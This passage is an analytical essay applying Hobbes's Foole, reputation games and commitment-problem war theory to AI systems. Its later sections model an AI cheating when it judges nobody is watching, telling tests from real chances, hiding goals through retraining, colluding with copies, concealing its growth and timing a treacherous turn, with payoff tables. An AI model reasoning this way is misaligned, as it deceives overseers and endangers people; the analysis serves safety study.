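Kavka suggested how Hobbes could answer an objection that Kavka himself had raised. Darwall (2008) explains in *Hobbes IV*, a set of lecture notes, that when the stakes are very high and the evidence is poor, it may be wiser to adopt a rule than to judge each case separately. The rule would be to keep every covenant unless keeping it threatens one's life. Darwall compares breaking covenants to playing Russian roulette for prizes with a gun that has a great many chambers. A sensible person might refuse to play, however good the prize. Lovett similarly reads Hobbes's reply as an incompletely worked-out claim that it is prudent to bind oneself.

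The comparison with roulette is less decisive than it looks, because people accept a small risk of death whenever they drive to a shop, and few would call them irrational. Poor evidence about the chance of discovery does not by itself change the merchant's calculation. If he thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 3 per cent, his expected loss is still 4, as it was at 2 per cent.

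His errors do change the calculation if they tend to run in one direction. Suppose that when he estimates a 2 per cent chance of discovery, the true chance is equally likely to be 2 or 10 per cent. The average is then 6 per cent and the expected loss is 12, so he should pay his debt. People who would profit from being unobserved probably do tend to overestimate how well they have hidden, and a fixed rule might serve them better than their own judgment. This is a sensible argument for such people to be honest, but it doesn't apply to someone whose estimates are good.

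The Foole could also adopt the rule of keeping every covenant except when the prize is vast and discovery is nearly impossible. This is close to the policy of the sensible knave, whom Hume imagined a century after *Leviathan* in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. The knave accepts that honesty is usually the best policy but takes advantage of the exceptions. Hume admits that such a man would be hard to convince. He appeals to the peace of mind that honest people value, and adds that knaves who intend to cheat only in moderation often give in to temptation and lose their reputations.

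### Guilt and suspicion

Robson considers the covert, long-term Fool, who cheats in secret and has many years ahead of him, and looks for harms he would suffer even if nobody found out. If c is the harm from guilt, the Fool benefits from breach only when G > qL + c, where G is his gain, q is the chance that he is caught, and L is what he loses if he is. The harm from guilt remains even when q is zero.

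Robson thinks the first breach causes the most guilt. Someone who has never broken a covenant might find the guilt almost intolerable. Each later breach adds less, but the total keeps growing. Oddly, this means a perfectly rational person who was sensitive enough to guilt could never become a Fool, because his first breach would have to be irrational. If he did start and then became numb to guilt, Robson expects he would break many more covenants and so run a greater risk of being caught.

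Robson sees that this does not cover everyone. Some people already feel so guilty about other things that a first broken covenant would add little. Practised cheats may also get better at hiding their breaches, which could offset the added risk of more attempts. He replies that nobody can know beforehand how his own conscience will react, and that a rational person should take that risk seriously. This reply has some force for a first breach, but it weakens once the Fool has broken a few covenants without feeling guilty. As the merchant's case shows, a growing number of breaches is a reason to stop only if the risk of each one also rises.

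Robson also argues that a successful cheat learns how easy cheating is and begins to wonder how often his friends and business partners have cheated him. The better he is at escaping detection, the worse his opinion of other people becomes. Robson thinks living with such suspicion could be unbearable. In a society where most people already cheat, though, the Fool might have to put up with it, because keeping his word would only let others exploit him.

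To meet that difficulty, Robson turns to an argument that doesn't depend on feelings. If a man knows that other people are much like him, whether he keeps or breaks his covenants is evidence of whether they will keep theirs. Decision theorists disagree about whether this gives him a good reason to keep them, since a choice he makes in secret doesn't cause anyone else's.

Humans feel guilt, and suspecting others makes them miserable, but an AI would not necessarily have either feeling. An AI that discovered how easily others could cheat it would learn something useful and might not suffer from knowing it. Kavka's rule also depends partly on human weaknesses, because an agent with accurate records of how often breaches are discovered would need the rule less.

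But an AI may struggle to tell when nobody is watching. Its developers can put it in a staged situation, record everything it does, and run the same test thousands of times with small changes. An opportunity to cheat that looks unusually safe might be a test, so even an AI that calculates well could be badly wrong about q. The argument from similar agents also applies far better to copies of one AI than to any two humans.

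### What a community has to know

Hobbes's argument is about what the community does, which depends on what its members know about one another. In *Covenants and reputations*, Vanderschraaf (2007) studies this with a model he calls the Covenant Game.

Two people who meet can each perform, double-cross or boycott. If both perform, each receives 1. If either boycotts, there is no deal and both receive 0. A person who double-crosses a partner who performs receives 1 + *g*, and the partner loses *l*. If both double-cross, each loses *c*, which is less than *l* and may be zero.

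The option to boycott brings the game closer to Hobbes's account, in which a covenant-breaker is shut out of the group. It also makes misconduct easier to recognize. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a person can punish a cheat only by cheating him in return, and an onlooker may not be able to tell the punisher from another cheat. In the Covenant Game, people punish by refusing to deal, so double-crossing is always an offence.

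Vanderschraaf then considers a large community whose members keep changing partners. Everyone starts out innocent, and members keep their covenants with the innocent and boycott the guilty. A member becomes guilty by breaking a covenant with an innocent partner or by making one with a guilty partner, even if he keeps it. The second rule gives members a reason not to make covenants with a known cheat.

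Let x be a person's chance of meeting a partner in any period. Following this strategy for ever is worth x/(1 − δ). Cheating brings in at most 1 + g, and after that everyone boycotts the cheat. Universal shunning of offenders is therefore an equilibrium if

δ ≥ (1 + g − x)/(1 + g).

If g is 1 and people meet a partner every period, δ must be at least 0.5. If they meet a partner only half the time, δ must be at least 0.75, because they lose less from a boycott.

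This assumes that everyone learns who is guilty. Vanderschraaf next supposes that the community learns of an offence with probability q, as if from a public broadcast, and that otherwise nothing happens to the offender. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (1 + g − x)/(1 + g − x + qx).

When x is 1, this reduces to g/(g + q), the rule for a second performer with the future loss multiplied by q. If g is 1, the threshold is 0.5 when discovery is certain (q = 1), 0.91 when q is 0.1, and 0.99 when q is 0.01. When q is zero, no amount of patience is enough.

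In this version, even the victim goes on dealing with a cheat whose offence nobody has announced, because if he alone refused, the next broadcast might name him as the guilty one. Punishment therefore depends on common knowledge of who the offender is, and private knowledge of the breach is of little use.

Mistakes cause further trouble, because if each person has even a small chance of making one in each period, everyone will eventually be boycotting everyone else. A community can avoid this by forgiving offenders after a time, but then its members must know when each offence took place as well as who committed it. Vanderschraaf takes another solution from a study of medieval merchants, in which a trader who has been cheated can complain to a judge at the fair. A merchant found guilty must pay compensation or lose the right to trade there. The judge can enforce this without soldiers, but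 the arrangement is already a step towards Hobbes's common power.

### When gossip is all there is

Hobbes's state of nature has no judge and no public announcements, but people could still talk to each other privately. An early computer model by Richard Gaylord and Louis D'Andria suggested that this would be enough for the risk of a bad reputation to work. Vanderschraaf repeated their experiment and then changed it.

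The model has a square grid of 2,500 cells whose edges wrap around, with 70 per cent of the cells occupied. Each agent turns in a random direction and moves into the next cell if it is empty. Two agents that face each other play the Covenant Game. Half the agents keep their agreements with anyone they don't believe has cheated. They also keep a blacklist of known cheats, which they exchange with their partners. The other half are Fooles. In the original experiment, the Fooles double-crossed every new partner but never lied about who had cheated. Word of them spread quickly, and after 500 rounds they had done much worse than the honest agents.

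Vanderschraaf's more sophisticated Fooles double-cross only a third of the time, at random, and put their victims on their own blacklists. An honest agent who has just had a fair deal with such a Foole has no reason to doubt the Foole's blacklist, so he starts to boycott innocent people, who can then no longer warn him. Under the same conditions as before, these Fooles did better than the honest agents at every stage.

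He ran further experiments over 1,000 rounds, varying the number of Fooles and how often they cheated.

| Share of Fooles | How often they cheat | Do they lie about victims? | Who does better on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Always | No | Fooles |
| 25% | One-third of the time | Yes | Fooles at first, honest agents later |
| 50% | One-third of the time | Yes | Fooles |
| 75% | One-third of the time | Yes | Fooles, while honest agents lose more and more |
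| 50% | Three-quarters of the time | Yes | Fooles until about round 600, then honest agents narrowly |
| 90% | Three-quarters of the time | Yes | Fooles |

These simple experiments each involve only two kinds of agent, and no agent changes strategy, leaves, or joins. The sophisticated Fooles also differ from the naive ones in two ways, so comparing them does not show how much of the sophisticated Fooles' success came from lying. The runs with more frequent cheating suggest that cheating less often also helped, since Fooles who lied but cheated three-quarters of the time lost their lead when half the population was honest.

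Still, the results weaken Hobbes's reply. Gossip deterred the Foole when honest agents made up three-quarters of the population, but Hobbes cannot assume that most people around the Foole are honest, least of all in a state of nature. Vanderschraaf concludes that reputation can enforce covenants where a reliable institution publicly identifies offenders. It might do so without any threat of force, though Hobbes would not have agreed.

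### The Foole with a ring

In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf imagines a Foole who can hide his breaches completely. The Foole has a ring like the one in Plato's *Republic*, which a Lydian shepherd uses to become invisible, kill the king and take the kingdom. The Foole's ring can also make him look like somebody else. He makes a covenant while disguised as another man and vanishes when his turn comes to perform, and the community punishes the man he impersonated.

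One answer is that the Foole could lose the ring, or its power could run out, and people might then punish him severely for everything he had done with it. Vanderschraaf imagines a community that forgives ordinary offenders once they have made amends but never forgives anyone it discovers has used a ring. If the chance of discovery in each period is high enough and people value the future enough, the Foole does better by keeping his covenants.

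This answer is stronger if a breach that stays hidden today can still be discovered years later. Suppose that discovery would cost the merchant 200 whenever it came, and that he faces a 2 per cent chance of it in every later period instead of only once. If his δ is 0.99, his expected loss has a present value of about 133, compared with 4 before. If his δ is 0.5, it is still only about 4. Lasting evidence therefore deters patient agents much more than impatient ones, provided that others can still punish them when they find it.

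Vanderschraaf's other answer works even if nobody ever identifies the Foole. Each time an unknown cheat exploits someone, the victim may lose patience and never perform for anyone again. The victim's later partners then suffer, and some of them give up too. The distrust spreads until nobody will make covenants with anyone, including the Foole. If the Foole values the future enough, he should avoid starting this collapse.

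This answer is harder to believe. In a large community, the distrust would take a long time to reach the Foole, so he would give it less weight. The answer also requires victims to refuse all dealings for good, even though they would lose the help of every honest person they meet. The Foole has no particular reason to expect his neighbours to be so unforgiving. Vanderschraaf states theorems for both answers, with proofs in an unpublished manuscript, but calls both answers inconclusive.

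### Who gets the bad name when an AI cheats?

Each person in Vanderschraaf's model has one body and one record, and even the ring hides only the connection between them. With an AI, it is less clear what the record should be attached to. People could blame the copy that broke the agreement, every copy of the same model, or the company that developed the model.

Blaming the copy works badly if the copy can easily come back under another name. Vanderschraaf's community treats everyone as innocent at first, so an AI that could freely open new accounts could cheat under a fresh name every time. If each new name reduces the AI's payoff by K, it still benefits from doing this whenever K is less than g, the extra gain from cheating. This holds however patient the AI is and however reliably people detect its breaches, because the record attached to the old name no longer affects it.

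People can respond by distrusting newcomers. They might start with small deals or ask for a deposit that the AI would forfeit by cheating. Either would make it less attractive to start over under a new name, but would also burden honest newcomers, and almost all AI systems may be newcomers. A deposit also requires the AI to own something it would mind losing.

Erasing a copy's memory leaves its bad reputation intact, since that depends on what other people remember. But an AI that forgets each conversation cannot boycott those who cheated it unless someone else keeps a record and shows it to both parties. And if a copy expects to end with the conversation and cares about nothing afterwards, its reputation cannot matter to it, which makes it an extreme case of Robson's short-term Fool.

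Erasing the memory doesn't make the AI more trustworthy either. Copies of a model run on the same weights, the numbers adjusted in training that largely determine how the model behaves. If one copy breaks an agreement, another copy in the same situation will probably do so too, whether or not it remembers anything. So it makes more sense to blame the model than the copy.

Reputation could then be a stronger deterrent for an AI than for any human. Suppose a thousand copies of a model each have future trade worth 200, and one of them can gain 10 by a breach with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery. A lone trader would have an expected loss of only 0.2, so it would profit from cheating. But if discovery would lead people to stop trading with every copy, the breach puts 200,000 at risk, and the expected loss is 200.

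Robson's argument from similar agents strengthens the case further. If all thousand copies have the same opportunity to cheat and reason in the same way, they will probably all cheat or all refuse. If they all cheat, people have about a 63 per cent chance of discovering at least one breach. Together the copies would gain 10,000 and expect to lose about 126,000. This hardly depends on whether a choice can be evidence about choices it does not cause, because copies with the same goals could agree on a policy in advance.

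Both calculations assume that each copy cares about what the others lose. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals might act as a single decision-maker, which would support this assumption. A copy that cared only about its own trade would still face an expected loss of 0.2 for a single breach.

People would also have to be willing to punish every copy of a model for what one copy did. That is not always reasonable, because copies can receive different instructions and work with different information. A breach might be the fault of a customer who told the AI to cheat. If many businesses relied on the model and could not easily stop using it, they might prefer to believe this explanation even when it was false.

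The developer's reputation lasts longer than that of either the copy or the model. The developer also has customers and property, and people can sue it. But its losses deter a misaligned AI only if they lead the developer to do something the AI wants to avoid. Retraining the model is a real punishment if it removes the AI's goals, even though the successor starts with a clean reputation. If the successor secretly keeps the old goals, the AI has avoided that punishment and its successor doesn't inherit the bad reputation.

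### Logs, records and false accusations

AI systems can leave much better evidence than people do. A company can record every message its AI sends and every action it takes, and investigators can search those logs years later with better tools. This makes a breach more likely to be discovered and keeps the risk of discovery alive for years, which matters most to an AI that cares about distant consequences. The logs help only if the AI cannot alter them and someone reads them.

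Even accurate logs do not make a breach common knowledge in a community. A developer that finds a breach in its own records has good reasons to fix the problem quietly, because publicity would drive away customers. Other people would then go on dealing with the model as if it had committed no breach. In the Covenant Game, this would be an offence that was never broadcast. So a register of breaches would have to be kept by someone who does not lose money by publishing them.

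Vanderschraaf uses credit cards to show what such an institution can do. A shopkeeper accepts a stranger's card because credit bureaus collect reports on borrowers and everyone knows the screening is reliable. The system would break down if too many reports were false or if someone tampered with the network. An AI agent could carry a similar credential, stating which model it runs on and who is responsible for its debts. The credential would be of little use if other agents could forge it or lend it to each other.

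False reports may be the more serious danger. Vanderschraaf's sophisticated Fooles succeeded by accusing their victims, but only one meeting at a time. An AI with many accounts could pose as hundreds of people making the same accusation and invent convincing evidence for it. If people responded by ignoring unproven complaints, honest victims would find it harder to warn others, which would help the Foole just as much. Identities that are easy to create therefore weaken reputation by letting cheats shed a bad record or give one to somebody else.

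### Would other AIs punish the offender?

The argument so far assumes that only the people an AI cheated, or might cheat next, would punish it. If AI systems also traded with each other, an AI that broke an agreement with people would have more to lose, provided the other AIs then refused to deal with it. Whether they would refuse depends on how they interpreted the breach.

Hobbes's confederates expel a covenant-breaker because he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Other AIs might conclude the same about an AI that deceived the people who had given it computing power. If it kept its word only while its partners could hurt it, any AI that might one day be the weaker partner would have reason to worry. This resembles Hobbes's point that a successful rebel teaches others to rebel.

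But the other AIs might learn much less than that from the breach. An AI could treat agreements with people as worthless and still keep its agreements with other AIs, as members of a criminal gang may rob strangers and keep faith with one another. If the other AIs believed this, they would have no reason to fear for themselves. They would then lose the benefits of trade by shunning the offender and gain nothing in return, unless others would punish them for trading with it. Vanderschraaf's model includes a rule that makes people guilty for dealing with the guilty. This rule would create that threat of punishment, but only if the AIs had already adopted it and counted breaches against people as offences.

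The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason why they might. In his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, he argued that people should worry less about whether future robots share their values than about whether the robots keep a common law. Robots with different aims would need law to keep the peace among themselves. If they used the same law with people, people could live safely beside far more capable robots, much as pensioners can live comfortably in a country that respects their savings. An AI that robbed people would weaken the rules that protected its own property.

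The argument depends on the same law applying to AIs and people. AIs could agree that contracts among themselves are binding and that contracts with people are not. Human societies have often protected the property of some people but not others without their laws collapsing. It is easier to explain why members of a strong group should treat each other fairly than why they should treat a weak group fairly. AIs would also be fairly easy to tell apart from people, so an AI could support robbing people without fearing that it would be robbed next.

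Hanson's argument is stronger if the AIs differ greatly in power. A weaker AI might then suspect that only those who could defend themselves would keep their rights. It would have some reason to defend people's rights, since a precedent for violating them could later be used against it. How much this would restrain the strongest AIs depends on whether they needed the weaker ones.

The AIs might also collude. If most of them were copies of one model, or had compatible goals, they might trust each other without any law and divide what they took from people. An AI that broke an agreement with people would then be helping the other AIs, and its reputation among them would improve.

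## What changes when the agent expects to grow stronger?

A merchant who considers cheating his supplier faces much the same choice every month. The sum he could keep, the chance of discovery and the trade at risk don't change, so if honesty is in his interest one month, it is in his interest the next. The standard repeated game likewise presents the same choice every round. But for an agent that expects to grow stronger, a breach that would probably fail today may be certain to succeed in ten years. Such an agent can have good reason to keep its word now and equally good reason to break it later, without any change in what it wants.

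Hobbes, who took people to be roughly equal, had little cause to consider such an agent.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the first well-known statement of the problem for AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he named it the treacherous turn. In his account, a weak AI cooperates, and does so more as it becomes more intelligent. Once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning, takes control of the world and reshapes it to suit its own goals.

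*Scheming AIs* (2023) points out that this definition does not require the AI to have planned its good behaviour as a way of getting power, though some other definitions do. An AI might cooperate for years because cooperating was its best option each day, and stop when it no longer was.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats the treacherous turn as a problem of trust and compares it to *King Lear*. Before dividing his kingdom, Lear asks his three daughters how much they love him. The two eldest flatter him, take their shares and then turn on him. In Hobbes's terms, Lear performs first and gives up the power that could have made his daughters perform. The survey also argues that an AI with unwanted goals would undermine those goals by revealing them while people could still modify it or shut it down.

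*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn in simple environments. The agents learned by trial and error, with a signal or a second agent standing for the human observer and rewards that favoured a turn. None of the agents learned to turn by itself, but the researchers could easily plant the behaviour by corrupting the training data or by having an agent imitate examples of it. The negative result is weak evidence about more capable systems, because a simple agent has to discover the benefits of waiting by chance, while an agent that can plan may work them out in advance.

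### When to break the agreement

Suppose that an AI gains 3 a year from cooperation. It can break the agreement once, gaining 200 if the breach succeeds and nothing if it fails. Either way, all dealings then end. The chance of success is 0.1 in the first year and rises by 0.1 a year until it reaches 1 in the tenth.

By waiting a year, the AI gains another year of trade and better odds, but everything after that comes later. If the present chance of success is p, a breach now is worth 200p. A breach next year is worth

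3 + δ × 200(p + 0.1).

With a δ of 0.5, breaking the agreement is worth 20 in the first year, 23 in the second and 19.5 in the third. The AI therefore breaks it in the second year, when it has a four-in-five chance of failing. With a δ of 0.95, it waits until the tenth year, when it cannot fail. With a δ of 0.99, it never breaks the agreement, because endless trade is worth 300 and certain success is worth only 200.

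| Discount factor | Worth of endless trade | Best year to strike | Chance of success then | Worth of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 2nd | 0.2 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 3rd | 0.3 | 34.5 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 5th | 0.5 | 49.8 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 10th | 1 | 95.9 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 10th | 1 | 148.2 |
| 0.99 | 300 | Never | – | 300 |

Up to a point, more patience delays the breach and makes it more likely to succeed. Patience prevents the breach only when δ is above 0.985. Between about 0.885 and 0.985, the AI keeps the agreement for nine years and then breaks it, when nobody can enforce it any longer.

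Growth alone causes this. If the chance of success stayed at 0.1, an AI with a δ of 0.95 would keep its word forever, because the gamble would be worth 20 and the trade would be worth 60.

If the same AI never considered waiting and only compared a breach today with endless trade, it would breach in the fourth year, when the gamble is worth 80, and would fail six times in ten. An AI that breaks its agreement without having planned to is therefore less dangerous than one that has planned to from the start.

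Since δ includes the chance that dealings continue, the example also applies to an AI whose owner may replace it. If a perfectly patient AI has a 50 per cent chance of being replaced each year, its δ is 0.5 and it plans to strike in the second year. It has a 50 per cent chance of lasting that long and then a 20 per cent chance of winning, so people face a 10 per cent risk of a successful breach. If the owner cuts the yearly chance of replacement to 5 per cent, the AI waits until the tenth year, when it is certain to win. It has a 63 per cent chance of lasting that long, so the risk to people rises to 63 per cent. If the yearly chance is 1 per cent, the AI never strikes. Making an AI's position somewhat more secure can therefore be worse for people than either leaving it insecure or making it very secure.

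All these figures assume that the AI values an even chance of 200 as highly as a certain 100, though most people would not. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book led by Katja Grace (2014), one commenter doubted that the United States after 1945 would have accepted an even chance of destruction in return for an even chance of dominating the world. The commenter thought that an AI that lacked such caution and wanted resources far beyond Earth might take the gamble. A cautious AI would wait longer for better odds, but its caution would not protect anyone once it was certain to succeed.

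### When the prize is an income

The AI with a δ of 0.99 keeps its word only because the prize comes once while trade goes on for ever. Someone who seizes a factory or a country usually expects it to yield something every year. Suppose that a successful breach brings the AI 10 a year from then on. Once success is certain, it compares

10/(1 − δ) with 3/(1 − δ).

At a δ of 0.5, breach is worth 20 and trade is worth 6. At 0.99, they are worth 1,000 and 300. Breach is worth more than three times as much in both cases, because a patient agent values the stolen income more as well as the trade. Patience therefore no longer protects the partners, and any AI with a δ above about 0.86 waits until the tenth year and then breaches.

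The same difference explains an apparent conflict between two accounts of repeated dealings. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. He argues that no prospect of future dealings, however long, can make them cooperate, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. In Salib and Goldstein's model, however, enough trade outweighs any attack, because the attacker's gain is fixed. A gunslinger who expects to enjoy the town for the rest of his life after the killing gains more the longer that life is, so a longer future makes both killing and peace more attractive.

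In the example with a yearly income, the AI keeps its word only if trade yields at least as much each year as a breach would, after allowing for the chance that the breach fails. One safeguard is for people to remain worth trading with. Another is to keep the AI's chance of success down to 0.3, so that a breach worth 10 a year has an expected value of 3 a year.

This is more demanding than it sounds. Salib and Goldstein argue that people do not need a perfect way to shut down a dangerous AI, since one that worked with some probability would still give the AI a lot to lose from conflict. With these figures, it would have to work at least seven times in ten. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced computer chips in an emergency, which would hurt an AI far more than it hurt people. If that system halved the AI's income from a breach, a shutdown method that worked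 four times in ten would be enough.

### What good conduct proves

Suppose again that there is a single prize of 200, and that people have made an agreement with an AI whose character they don't know. The AI may be a type that keeps its word however strong it becomes, an impatient type with a δ of 0.5, or a patient type with a δ of 0.95. At the start, people think the three types are equally likely.

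All three AIs would behave well in the first year, and the impatient one would strike in the second. If nothing happens by the end of the second year, people can rule out the impatient AI. The chance that they are dealing with the trustworthy AI then rises from a third to a half, but so does the chance that they are dealing with the patient one, which is more dangerous than the impatient one. They learn nothing more from the next seven years of perfect conduct, because the two remaining kinds of AI act identically until the tenth year.

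An agent's good conduct while it is weak is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong. It shows mainly that the agent does not gamble on bad odds. Hobbes's confederates can judge a man by his past because his position next year will be much like his position now. But people watching an AI grow stronger need to know what it would do in circumstances that have not yet arisen, and they can learn this from a test only if the AI believes that a breach would succeed.

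This is also a problem for an AI that would keep its word, because behaving honestly now can't prove that it will do so later. Its partners have to decide what to do about it before the tenth year.

### Why the partners might attack first

People can see that an AI is growing stronger and work out what may follow. War with it would destroy things that both sides want, so there should be some way to divide them that both prefer to fighting. Fearon argues that rational opponents may still fight, because nobody can make the side that is growing stronger keep to the division later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a promise that one of them will later have reason to break.

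*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) sets out when this leads to war. In its model, two sides divide a yearly income worth 1. Either side can fight, and the winner takes all the income from then on, but war permanently destroys part of it.

Salib and Goldstein give figures that fit this model. If war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40 per cent by fighting, so both would prefer an equal split.

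Suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise next year from 0.5 to 0.9 and stay there. It could then expect 0.72 a year from fighting, so it will accept nothing less, and people will keep at most 0.28. They can't rely on any promise the AI makes today to leave them more. With a δ of 0.9, fighting now is worth 4 to people. Even if the AI let them have the whole income this year, waiting would be worth only 1 + 9 × 0.28, or 3.52. So people do better to attack now, although an equal split forever would have given each side 5.

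In general, according to Powell, conflict follows when the shift in power in a single period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting:

δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Here B is the present value of all the income, and M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining sides can each secure by fighting. In the example, the left side is 0.9 × 7.2 − 4, or 2.48, and the right side is 10 − 8, or 2. If war destroys a fraction d of the income and both sides are very patient, the condition is met when the rising side's chance of winning jumps by more than d/(1 − d). If war destroys 20 per cent of the income, the jump must be more than 0.25.

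The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Suppose the AI's chance of winning still rises to 0.9, but by 0.1 a year over four years. The AI would let people have the whole income during those years, because it gains more by growing than by fighting. Waiting is then worth about 5.3 to people, and they have no reason to attack. But if their δ is 0.99, waiting is worth about 31 and fighting now is worth 40, because for very patient people four good years don't make up for a poor share ever after. The patience that Hobbes's reply depends on therefore gives the declining side a stronger motive for war.

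Fearon reaches a harsher result with different assumptions. He treats the cost of war as a single loss, c, and lets the rising side set the terms. If its chance of winning rises from p₁ to p₂, the declining side attacks when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

With a δ of 0.9 and a rise from 0.5 to only 0.6, people would attack unless war cost them at least four years of the whole income. Under Powell's assumptions, a rise of that size would not have led to war. Whether people would attack therefore depends largely on whether the damage would last. A war fought across the world's cities might do lasting damage, but switching off a model that has not yet escaped its owner's control might do little damage, and only once, which makes an early attack tempting.

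Fearon stresses that the declining side in these models attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, and it need not fear destruction to do so. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would press its claims in the Balkans, and Russia could not credibly promise that it wouldn't. Better understanding between the two sides would not help, because each side in these models already knows exactly what the other wants. A tool that let people read an AI's goals could prevent a war that would start by mistake, but it would not remove this motive.

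The danger extends to rivals who have no agreement with the AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to states and finds a significant risk that one state will attack its rivals pre-emptively while they are developing advanced AI.

### What the growing agent does about it

An AI that expects people to attack has a reason to strike first. In the earlier example with a single prize, an AI with a δ of 0.95 would like to wait until it is certain to succeed. If it knows that people will shut it down before its chance of success reaches 0.6, it does best to strike when that chance is 0.5. Watchfulness brings the conflict forward, but it gives people an even chance of winning instead of none.

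An advantage in striking first makes matters worse. Powell treats it as another shift in power, because a side that keeps talking gives the other the chance to strike. Suppose each side has a 0.65 chance of winning if it attacks first and a 0.35 chance if the other does, and that war again destroys 20 per cent. Each could then expect 52 per cent by attacking first, and no division can give both of them that much.

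Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars. Even the leaders of July 1914, who held extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. An AI and its owner may be closer to the pure case, since an owner can delete a model in moments and a model might copy itself elsewhere just as fast. Salib and Goldstein add that a company that shuts down its AI gets most of the benefit, while much of the danger falls on others the AI might attack in response. The company would then consider only part of the danger when deciding whether to shut the AI down.

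In the models of Fearon and Powell, at least the growing side wants peace while it grows. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point to Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war anyway. An AI might do the same if it expected its position to get worse before it became strong, for example because its owner planned to replace it.

An AI that expects to grow stronger might try to make people less afraid of it. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to give up some of its new strength, since that may save it from attack. An AI could accept limits on its growth for the same reason, if people had some way to hold it to them. But it could also hide its growth, which would calm people just as well and require it to give up less. An AI that seems to be growing slowly should therefore reassure people only if they have measured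 its abilities well.

### Giving away power a little at a time

So far the AI's power has grown by itself, but people would add to it if they compensated the AI with computing power. Fearon discusses the same difficulty with territory. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, partly because the Finns thought Stalin would use them to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both sides would have liked to avoid.

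Powell reports a later result of Fearon's that small concessions can prevent such a war. If each one changes the balance of power only slightly, the two sides never fight. War requires a large jump, again more than 0.25 if war destroys 20 per cent. This seems to favour making concessions to an AI in small steps, but that would not help if a modest amount of extra computing power suddenly made the AI much more capable.

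The resulting peace may also be bad for people, who could avoid war at every step and still lose nearly everything. In Fearon's model, the stronger side makes one demand after another, each just small enough that the other side would rather give in than fight.

### Rights that postpone a conflict

Salib and Goldstein consider how their own proposal might go wrong in this way. They imagine a moderately powerful AI that would attack people at once if it had no rights. Because people let it own property and make contracts, it trades instead. It uses its growing wealth to become more powerful, until it needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, and then it attacks. If it had attacked at the start, people might have won and learned not to build such systems again, but now they have no chance of winning.

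Three conditions have to hold for rights to increase the danger in this way:

1. The AI has moderate power when people grant it rights.
2. It can use those rights to become significantly more powerful.
3. It becomes a high-power AI, which would face no meaningful cost in a conflict and gain nothing from further trade.

The first two conditions are easy to meet. Salib and Goldstein expect moderately powerful systems to be typical in the short and medium term, and they describe the rights they propose as especially empowering. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third condition, which they think only an extremely powerful AI could satisfy. It would need weapons that were cheap, left the world's resources intact, and worked too fast for people to destroy those resources out of spite.

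The third condition describes an AI that is certain to win without losing anything, but many weaker AIs would also be worth worrying about. As Salib and Goldstein say, an AI has reason to attack if it expects to gain more by doing so than by continuing to cooperate. In the example with a yearly income, that happens once its chance of success passes 0.3, while it still has a lot to lose and still profits from trade.

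They still argue for granting AIs rights because of what they expect to happen without them. Rights make little difference to an AI with low or high power, because the outcome of a conflict with either is settled in advance. They consider conflict with a moderately powerful AI practically assured if it has no rights, so granting rights can only prevent the conflict or delay it.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely the early conflict is. Suppose people would lose it half the time, rights would prevent it, and people would be sure to lose any later conflict. If the early conflict is certain without rights, granting them makes defeat less likely as long as the chance of a later conflict is below 50 per cent. If the chance of an early conflict is only 20 per cent, the chance of a later one has to be below 10 per cent. Salib and Goldstein conclude that early conflict is nearly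 certain because they treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, and they acknowledge that other games might describe it better.

Delay is still useful because people would benefit from trade in the meantime and could strengthen their defences. Salib and Goldstein point out that the danger comes from the difference between the two sides' abilities, so people can also preserve the balance by becoming more capable themselves.

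They recognize the motive for attacking a rising power early, which they call the Thucydides Trap after the Greek historian's explanation of the war between Athens and Sparta. They think that this motive would further weaken a bare promise not to delete an AI, but that trade avoids the trap by making both sides better off.

In Powell's terms, trade increases the share of the total that war would destroy. If war would destroy half of the total, including all future trade, no jump in the AI's chance of winning could be large enough to meet his condition. So Salib and Goldstein are right when trade makes up a large enough part of what both sides have. Smaller amounts of trade leave the trap in place but increase the shift in power needed to trigger it. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs a right to improve themselves, partly because people who expected an AI to become much stronger might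 stop honouring its other rights.

They would rather grant AIs rights too early than too late. People could keep all the value of a weak AI's work, so giving some of it up would be evidence that they meant to cooperate. That might reassure the AI about what people intend now, but a commitment problem concerns what people will have reason to do later.

Salib and Goldstein are not very worried that early rights would be impossible to withdraw. They expect that people would unite against AIs that did something terrifying, such as trying and failing to take over. That is plausible if the AI is impatient, since its first attempt will probably fail, but a patient AI may give no such warning.

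### Would any AI become strong enough?

The waiting AI is dangerous because its chance of success eventually becomes very high. Bostrom calls a lead that would let its holder dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". In Grace's discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2014 that such a lead would probably require a fast and unexpected jump in ability. He argued that a billion-dollar project could become 10,000 times more productive and still account for only a modest part of the world's output. But he allowed that what mattered could change suddenly. If AI research quickly became the world's most valuable activity, a company's share of the world's resources might rise from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent.

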